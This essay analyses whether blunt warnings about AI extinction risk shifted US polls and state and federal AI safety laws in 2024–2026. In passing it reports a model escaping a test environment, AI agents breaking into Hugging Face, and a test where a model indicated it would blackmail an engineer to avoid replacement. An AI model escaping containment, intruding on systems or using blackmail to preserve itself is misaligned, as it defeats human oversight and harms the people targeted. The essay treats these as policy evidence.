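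The second half of that verdict seems too harsh. In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable, so by September he had changed his public position a great deal, and three rivals had endorsed the new one. But we can't confidently give Coxon much of the credit. More than 1,100 AI company employees, including founders of Anthropic, had asked in July for the means to pace development, and Amodei could have been planning the essay for weeks.

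Coxon and Hubinger, whose posts started the episode, were blunt in different ways. Coxon named the harm and a possible policy but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability but asked for no policy. Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. A reader who saw both posts could easily have concluded that Anthropic's researchers put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10 percent, which neither man had said.

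### What pollsters asked

Pollsters had been asking Americans about extinction from AI for more than three years, but rarely in the same words. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth." YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a nearly identical question from late 2024. By March 2026, YouGov had asked about the same outcome but named "a technology" as the cause.

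Other polls asked how likely the catastrophe was. Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 adults in October 2025, and the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. All of these polls came before Coxon's post.

Public First conducted the first major poll on human extinction after the post, questioning 2,064 adults for Politico between September 13 and 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30.

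| Date | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | Survey reported by MarketingProfs | Nearly the same | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
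| By March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | The Argument | Likelihood of extinction from AI | About a quarter likely |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Public First for Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Released September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

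Differences in wording probably explain much of the apparent rise in the last column, where fear of extinction seems to have roughly doubled since 2024. People can say they are "concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. Quinnipiac also asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and it takes much less to agree with that than to fear that AI "will cause" the end of humanity.

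Even the two polls that look most comparable, Yahoo's in October 2025 and Politico's in September 2026, can't show whether belief that AI will destroy humanity rose or fell. SmarterArticles cites both and concludes that "the belief rose on cue." The share of believers rose 10 points, from 53 to 63 percent, if it includes everyone who told Public First that the risk was at least moderate. But people can call a risk moderate without thinking it likely. Hubinger, who puts the risk at a little over 10 percent, could reasonably call it moderate or even significant, and would still have to tell Yahoo's pollsters that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity. If only the 20 percent who called the risk "significant" and the 17 percent who called destruction "almost certain" count as believers, the share fell 16 points, to 37 percent.

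Polls about the likelihood of extinction also differ from each other. About half of Yahoo's respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but eight months later only about a quarter of The Argument's voters thought extinction was likely. Voters differ from adults in general, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Any effect of the September warnings would have to be very large to stand out among differences of this size.

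Other polls that month asked about concerns less severe than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October AP-NORC, a polling center at the University of Chicago, reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had already found in May that 71 percent held this view, so the warnings may not explain the AP-NORC result.

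### What changed after September 8?

Quinnipiac asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good, which Quinnipiac calls little changed from March. The increase in concern came earlier, as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac's report on the March results, already found that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good. This comparison comes closest to a good test of the warnings' effect, but the two polls are six months apart, and a good test would ask similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings.

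This is evidence against the idea that September transformed how Americans see AI, but weaker evidence about their views on extinction. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan meals might still answer that AI does more good than harm in her day-to-day life, even if she has just learned that its makers think it could kill her. Sampling error could also hide a small shift, since two polls of 1,000 people each can't reliably detect a change of less than about 4 points.

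Several other measures of concern about AI had been rising well before Coxon resigned. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center on August 18 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 37 percent in 2021, according to SmarterArticles. Gallup found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. If a poll showed more worry in September than in spring, the increase might simply have been a continuation of this trend.

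The warnings also came amid other AI news. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February 2026, that a version of its Mythos model escaped a test environment in April, and that the White House forced two of its models offline worldwide in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, adds that OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, had made people outside the industry pay attention. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, came out on the same day as Coxon's posts.

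Of these, the Hugging Face attack is the most serious rival explanation. It had already proved persuasive in Engagious's dial tests. Coxon's thread then gave millions of people a reason to read about it, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning warnings about rogue agents. The attack and the warnings may have reinforced each other, in which case their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

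Even a perfect before-and-after poll would have measured the combined effect of the whole week's events. By the time Public First began its interviews, people had heard from Coxon, Hubinger, the president and the heads of four AI companies. Only some of these speakers were blunt.

None of these polls shows whether the concern lasted. The pollsters did not re-interview the same people, and Quinnipiac's results, the last to cover human survival, came out only three weeks after the resignation. News stories usually fade faster than that, so the 73 percent was at least not measured during the initial excitement. A fair test would be to repeat YouGov's original 2023 question word for word several months later.

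### Worry, policy and action

If the warnings did raise concern, they don't seem to have produced a majority for a halt. Public First offered two choices, and 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47 percent chose the milder option of slowing down, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. The typical respondent is therefore closer to Amodei than to MIRI, although Quinnipiac's 30 percent is a large minority for a policy that advocates had often thought too extreme to mention.

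Support for regulation remained overwhelming. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Even after three weeks of news about AI that might kill everyone, Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warned of extinction meant it, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were a sales pitch. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks an executive is reckless has good reason to believe the executive's admission that the product is dangerous.

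What people did is harder to establish. SmarterArticles argues that Americans' behavior didn't change, and its most striking evidence is a London march of around 300 people, the largest protest yet about AI safety. But the march took place in another country on February 28, more than six months before the warnings. The article also notes that AI was missing from the 16 national worries in a Gallup survey, but Gallup conducted that survey in March, and respondents could choose only from the worries it listed.

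The Argument's poll is better evidence that AI had low salience, meaning that few people ranked it among the most important issues. In early June, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, far fewer than thought extinction likely. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, feared that only a crisis would change this. Without answers to the same question from October or November, we can't tell whether a crisis of confidence inside the AI companies was enough to do so.

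Coxon also gave frightened readers little to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI for Fortune, complained that he left people anxious and never told them what to do about it. He had mentioned a ban, which is for governments to decide, but he gave readers no petition to sign and no bill to ask for. Research on frightening messages suggests this was a mistake, since fear moves people more when they also learn of an action that would help. An advocate could easily have been just as blunt while asking readers to call their senators about a bill.

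### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and gone from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Because this comparison covers three years, it can't show how much of the rise followed Coxon's post. If liberals make up a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, the 19-point rise among them adds only about 5 points to the national figure.

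The other polls show gaps of very different sizes. The last row of the table comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist.

| Date | Answer | Left | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| May 9–11, 2026 | AI is moving too fast | Democrats 77% | Republicans 68% | 9 |
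| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Pause development | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% | 14 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are "very serious" | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

The September warnings may have widened the gap, which already existed in the spring. Trump began dismissing extinction fears on September 11, and people often adopt the views of politicians they support. Republicans had a week to hear him before September 18. The 24-point gap in the last row is what one would expect if some of them had followed his lead.

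A difference in the questions could also explain this. YouGov asked about AI risks of every kind, and Democrats may worry more about some risks other than extinction. Clearer Thinking, which studied Americans' concerns about AI before the warnings, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, but that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The parties remained fairly close on extinction itself. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, points out that the 17 percent who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

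The two groups of voters did differ over what to do. Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, but they were almost evenly divided on whether to pause (44 percent) or keep building (40 percent). Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 percent to 28. A Republican may take the danger seriously and still think falling behind China would be worse, which is roughly what J. D. Vance had said before the warnings.

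These figures only partly support moderates who expect blunt warnings to alienate conservatives. Conservatives polled by YouGov were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, with no sign of a backlash despite Yudkowsky's call for air strikes, a bestseller warning that everyone would die, and much ridicule. The same warnings may have helped persuade liberals, but they had no comparable effect on conservatives. If only one party embraces the cause, its prospects will depend on which party is in power.

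### The speaker or the message?

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. A view is one appearance of a post on a screen, so fewer than 169 million people saw it, and only about one view in 214 led to a like. Still, no similar post had come close to that many views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

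The warnings from Leike, Sharma and Coxon differed in how plainly they described the danger. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," a complaint that could apply in other industries. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril." Only Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, and by when. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, nevertheless calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and paddo treats all three as the same warning. Given the differences, Coxon's plainness remains a possible reason for his much larger audience.

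Plain speaking can't be the whole reason, because Geoffrey Hinton had spoken plainly too. After leaving Google in May 2023, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and he was far more eminent than a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was timing. In 2023 the public was still marveling at ChatGPT and had no quarrel with the industry. By September 2026, polls put opposition to a local data center at 71 percent or more, and people who were already angry about their electricity bills were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. That explanation would please advocates who want to recruit people through other grievances.

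Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, a claim seems plausible because people keep hearing it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. A cascade can start by chance, for instance if a few large accounts happen to share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The 169 million views are therefore no evidence that Coxon was right, and only weak evidence that his wording was better than Sharma's.

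For paddo, the response from colleagues mattered most. When earlier researchers resigned, their companies mostly stayed silent. This time Hubinger, the head of alignment science, agreed publicly and gave a number, which turned one man's accusation into something like an official disclosure. The timing supports this, because Hubinger's post was already up when nearly everyone came across the thread. The later endorsements from Pachocki and Amodei are weaker evidence, since they may have spoken up only because the thread was already famous.

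paddo follows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in calling this a preference cascade, in which people who have long held a view privately say so once others do. In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had complained of the reverse, a spreading silence. If a preference cascade happened in September, the most important audience for Coxon's bluntness was a few hundred colleagues.

Skeptics describe these events differently. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and several AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about extinction before he joined an AI company, and that this network arranged the publicity. Goertzel, an AI researcher, grants that the fear seems sincere. Lambert also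 suspects that Coxon asked for help spreading the posts, but considers this normal and thinks nobody foresaw the result.

Many people read Coxon's resignation as that of a programmer who had seen the latest models and been frightened by them. If he was already worried when he arrived, as Goertzel charges, his fear is weaker evidence about those models. The charge doesn't affect Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe, which Hubinger and Marks confirmed. Lambert, who considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, doubts the insiders more generally. He says that people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. An insider's position makes a warning more newsworthy and harder to dismiss as ignorance, but it doesn't make the insider's probability correct.

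Apart from what Coxon wrote about his own career and colleagues, a campaigner at MIRI could have written most of the thread, and MIRI's staff had been saying much of it for years. But they could not reveal what people at Anthropic thought. The events of September 2026 are therefore better evidence for candor among employees of AI companies than among professional advocates, whose opinions people already expect.

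Hubinger's number may have mattered in its own right. Christiano, who is at least as distinguished, endorsed the warning the same week, citing a "meaningful risk." Chivers led with Christiano at Semafor, but Tom's Hardware put "more than 10%" in its headline. A month later, SmarterArticles opened its account of the episode with odds of better than one in ten and omitted Christiano's phrase.

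## Which approach has moved lawmakers?

For a legislator who hears that AI may kill everyone, meeting with an advocate and agreeing in private are relatively easy. Agreeing in public is harder, and voting for a law that companies oppose is harder still. Soares found members of Congress who praised his book in private but none who would endorse it, so a legislator's taking one of these steps is weak evidence that they will take the next. The best-documented attempt to pass a law is a California bill that both sides of the dispute cite as evidence.

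### A bill that left out extinction

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. Fairly direct talk seems to have helped start the bill. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator at his office and heard months later that he had taken it seriously. Wiener had also attended salons in San Francisco where young researchers and activists discussed the future of AI. One of the bill's three co-sponsors was linked to the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 sentence about extinction.

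The California Legislature used more guarded language in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). In the opening findings, lawmakers warned that AI without proper human control could help people create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, but they did not mention extinction. They defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage caused by an AI acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. This definition would have covered an AI killing everyone, but also an AI carrying out an expensive act of sabotage.

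The bill would have done more than require annual safety reports, which is roughly how Soares describes it in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued. Someone who thinks extinction is 40 percent likely would still want much more than this.

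Wiener argued for the bill mostly by describing what criminals and terrorists might do with AI. He told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the bill dealt with harms people were already attempting, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* describes prominent people in the industry dismissing the bill's concerns as science fiction, though many of them had raised safety concerns themselves.

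Extinction came up in the debate even though the bill left it out. An opponent writing in From the New World attacked "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in "human extinction" and, the writer said, paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters linked to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things," according to Fortune (2024). These critics knew what the bill's backers believed because the backers had said it elsewhere. Mild wording in a bill can't hide much when the organization behind it has already published a statement on extinction.

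Many opponents had reasons to object to the bill that didn't depend on the warnings of extinction. In an *Open Letter*, 228 people, including professors and company founders, asked for a veto because they thought the bill would hold back open-source AI, investment and small businesses. They could have made the same objections to any costly bill, however its author described the danger.

### One veto, two lessons

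The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Soares's friend, who had helped draft the bill, concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker.

Soares concluded the opposite, that politicians had never understood the bill was about extinction. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who had said it would "entrench the tech incumbents." This is thin evidence, since neither man had a vote in California and both were talking about regulation in general. Soares concedes that the veto didn't help decide between his view and his friend's, since they each found support in it for what they already believed.

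The governor's explanation doesn't settle the question either. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

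Soares could fairly say that the first objection supports his side. Regulating AI by its use makes sense if AI is an ordinary tool. But someone who fears that a very capable system will escape human control wants to regulate the most capable systems however people use them, and in 2024 those were mostly the largest. The bill's findings never made that argument, so Newsom didn't have to answer it. Newsom's remark about false security is also close to Soares's complaint that the bill made annual reports look like an adequate response.

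The demand for evidence favors strategic moderation. In 2024 there was much better evidence that AI could help with cyberattacks than that it could wipe out humanity, and Newsom plainly preferred risks he could call known. If Wiener had based the whole bill on extinction, Newsom could more easily have objected that it lacked evidence.

The stated reasons may also have had little to do with the decision. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames a pressure campaign by an industry that did not want to be liable for the harm its models caused. Alexander, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, points to investors close to the governor. He thinks the most important may have been Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander doubts that anybody sincerely opposed it for covering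 too few models. His sources aren't neutral, since they had just lost a bitter fight. But if donors did decide the matter, the wording made little difference, because investors who dislike liability would dislike it whether or not extinction was mentioned.

Some people thought the veto was right on the merits. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy writer Dean Ball called the bill sweeping. For instance, it would have made data centers check who their large customers were, a major rule that hardly anyone had found time to debate. The bill was vetoed even though Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed was fair, according to Astral Codex Ten.

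### What California passed a year later

Ball advised safety advocates to break the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections, or transparency. Some of its supporters were instead considering allying with unions, actors and other critics of AI behind a much broader bill. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was closer to Ball's suggestion. It followed a report on frontier AI by academics and policy experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto.

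*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor." Developers of the largest models, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year, must publish an account of how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The bill also protects some employees who report dangers. It sets no safety standards of its own and omits its predecessor's shutdown rule and ban on dangerous releases.

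To satisfy opponents, lawmakers weakened even this version, removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company that has to publish a full safety framework, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

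Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" and promised that innovation would continue. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener had described the bill, which Anthropic supported, as turning companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law.

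The closest thing to a test of the friend's theory came when the same senator sent the same governor a weaker bill, and the governor signed it. AI had advanced in the meantime, and Newsom had received a report from his own experts, so the weakening may not have been the only reason he signed. Soares had said that the veto alone didn't show which of the two theories was right, but the later signing fits his friend's theory better.

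The bill's demands had become weaker, but its description of the danger had not. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists "loss of control" among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, next to hacking and biological attacks. The findings of SB 1047 did not include that phrase. The law also treats it as a safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The committee staff's analysis described a test in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, and quoted the 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI."

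The law still doesn't mention extinction. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Yet it is, if anything, blunter about the danger from AI itself than the bill that failed in 2024. Wiener gave up the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, and accepted much smaller penalties. The earlier bill therefore probably failed more because of what it would have made companies do than because of how frightening it sounded. That supports advocates who ask for less, but gives little support to those who avoid mentioning loss of control.

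SB 53 also prohibits frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their models' catastrophic risks, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company therefore can't defend itself with the distinction philosophers draw between lying and misleading. The law doesn't require a company to disclose the probability its chief executive assigns to human extinction.

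### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through something similar within a single year. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The statement's background notes went further, warning that AI posed "catastrophic risks to humanity," but only "in the wrong hands." They also quoted an international panel of experts on the possibility of "society losing control over general-purpose AI." Bioweapons and automated crime were the recurring examples.

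In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores, the sponsor in the other house, compared the bill to New York's cybersecurity rules, which had not driven Wall Street out of the state. Nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans in the legislature voted for the bill in June 2025.

Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains that the version the Senate passed would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The version agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December dropped the ban and capped fines at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

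What remains of New York's bill goes somewhat beyond California's law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and that fees on developers will pay for a new office to enforce the rules. It also accuses technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

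Sponsors in both states talked about weapons and crime, and in both the ban on dangerous releases was dropped before anything became law. In New York, the sponsors' language was mild and bipartisan support was high, but the strongest rule was still dropped. That is discouraging for moderates who hope milder language will win stronger rules than a blunt warning could.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a more encouraging example. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

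| Measure | Strongest duties on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | No release at unreasonable risk, ability to shut models down, yearly outside audits from 2026 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | No release at unreasonable risk, publish a safety protocol | Weakened before signature |
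| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish a detailed safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Law, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | Law, July 2026 |

The three laws that passed did so within ten months, and each was stronger than the one before, which is how Amodei hopes regulation will develop. But the audits in Illinois start two years later than those in SB 1047 would have, which is a long delay on Amodei's timeline for AI.

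An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 40 percent and wants a halt would see little progress toward one in these laws. They allow a company that believes it is about to build superintelligence to go ahead, as long as it publishes and follows a safety plan and submits to any required audits. The laws mainly provide information, which might persuade a later legislature to do more.

The information has gaps because California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so it would not qualify as a loss of control. It might qualify under the clause on deception, but that clause exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it.

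### Telling legislators plainly

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, has tried the blunter approach on members of the British Parliament. A team of three briefed them on the risk of extinction and asked them to support a public statement. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties have signed on. That count comes from ControlAI, but the organization publishes the names, and any politician listed without agreeing would presumably object.

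The statement repeats the 2023 warning about extinction and adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The supporters publicly warned of extinction, which many advocates assume politicians will not do. The statement does not ask for a halt or give a probability, so members who thought extinction unlikely could sign it, as with the 2023 statement. The request was also easy for members of the governing party to support, since their government had already made the promise.

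ControlAI has therefore shown that talk of extinction doesn't frighten away politicians who accept a meeting. It got the public endorsements that Soares could not get from Congress in 2025. It is less clear how much influence those endorsements have. The supporters include members of the House of Lords and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Ministers largely decide which bills Parliament has time for, and the government's promised AI bill was still stalled by the summer of 2026.

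In Washington, the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group founded in 2023, asked for much more. Its model bill, published in April 2024, would have required developers to get permits for the most dangerous kinds of AI work and allowed a new federal agency to halt such work in an emergency. Congress did not take up the bill, and the Center closed in 2025 after running short of money.

The group and others like it did gain access to lawmakers. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, complains that legislators turned to "doomer" organizations for guidance because they were "the only ones who showed up." It also credits them with influencing President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of very large models report to the government. A hostile source has some reason to exaggerate that influence, and President Trump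 revoked the order in January 2025. The Center's failure is also poor evidence against bluntness, because lobbyists with little money often fail whatever they say.

The table sets these campaigns beside MIRI's and Wiener's.

| Campaign | Private agreement | Public endorsement | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, US Congress | Some members praised the book | Bernie Sanders released a video of a briefing, and Brad Sherman held up the book at a hearing | None |
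| ControlAI, United Kingdom | Enough to win signatures | Over 100 parliamentarians, by its own count | None |
| Center for AI Policy, US Congress | Not known | None for its model bill | None |
| Wiener and allies, SB 1047 | Not known | Majorities in both houses | Vetoed |
| Wiener and allies, SB 53 | Not known | Majorities in both houses | Enacted |

Only the milder campaigns have gotten a law passed, but the two approaches faced different conditions. The blunt groups lobbied national legislatures, while the milder ones succeeded in states where a sitting legislator wrote the bill and one party controlled both houses. A British backbencher risks little by supporting a statement, whereas California legislators who voted for SB 1047 were defying companies and investors with a great deal of money at stake. Campaigners have tried both approaches in Congress, and neither has produced a law that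 restrains frontier AI. Soares advised putting a bill openly about extinction before the California legislature, but nobody has done so yet.

### Congress and Amodei's November plan

By 2026 a few members of Congress were talking about the danger in terms that Wiener had avoided. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. The program would test for signs of loss of control, and the department would also have to study how to oversee superintelligence. Sherman has also proposed his bill on keeping AI controllable.

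The insiders' warnings of September 2026 prompted more statements from lawmakers. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, said that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place," according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). He wanted mandatory safeguards and thorough testing. Taken literally, this is a call for a conditional slowdown, which would have been a bold position for a senator two years earlier. He justified it by citing "grave harm," which could mean extinction or many lesser harms.

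In November, Amodei turned his September call for a slowdown into a proposal for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

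This goes further than SB 1047, which would have left the decision to train a model with its developer, and much further than the disclosure rules that Amodei proposed in January as a first step. For an advocate who wants a halt, the waiting period matters most but also falls furthest short. If superintelligence were four such models away, the waits would delay it by eight months to a year in total. That might be long enough to notice a problem, but Amodei's critics at MIRI doubt that anyone could solve alignment in that time.

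David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. Vance had made much the same charge against regulation before Soares wrote his essay, and opponents of SB 1047 had called that bill a plot by the big AI companies, although OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Avoiding talk of doom doesn't seem to prevent the accusation, since critics have made it against both a bill about weapons and cyberattacks and a proposal from a man who warns his readers against "doomerism."

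The charge is easier to make against Amodei than against Wiener, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller competitor. But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's training runs. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither his plan nor the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

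## Do blunt voices help or hurt moderate ones?

MIRI's call for a worldwide halt can make Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days look cautious to a senator who might otherwise find it extreme. Some advocates conclude that the movement needs blunt groups to state the whole danger and moderate ones to negotiate laws. Amodei and Leicht fear that the blunt groups mostly make negotiating harder.

In sociology, a "radical flank effect" is an increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more extreme ones. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines explains that whether a group counts as radical or moderate depends on how legitimate its objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. By this definition, MIRI is partly radical and partly moderate. Few politicians would consider its demand, but it pursues that demand by writing books, briefing legislators and buying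 advertisements.

### How the influence could work

A blunt group could help moderate ones simply by making their proposals seem modest by comparison. Someone who has just heard a demand to shut down all frontier AI development may think a rule on reporting accidents is the least a government could do.

Bluntness could also make a taboo subject easier to discuss. An official who mentions human extinction risks much less ridicule if several others have already done so. In 2024 MIRI asked its readers to "normalize" the subject by discussing it with friends and family, because many people who knew about the danger had kept quiet for years. Moderates benefit if they can then say "loss of control" without seeming stranger than everyone else in the discussion.

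Blunt warnings also get news coverage, which can make AI a more important issue to voters. This gives legislators more reason to act on it, even if those voters dislike the people who gave the warnings.

The same publicity can hurt moderate voices through guilt by association, as Leicht warned. Blunt warnings can also polarize, attracting people who were already sympathetic and driving others away. Average support might not change, but a law that needs votes from both parties would become harder to pass. American liberals' and conservatives' views on AI have already diverged.

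Opponents can also treat the strongest demand as the real aim behind every smaller one. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." A legislator who wants only incident reports could have to defend an AI freeze. This is especially awkward for moderates who privately want one, since their opponents would be right about their aim.

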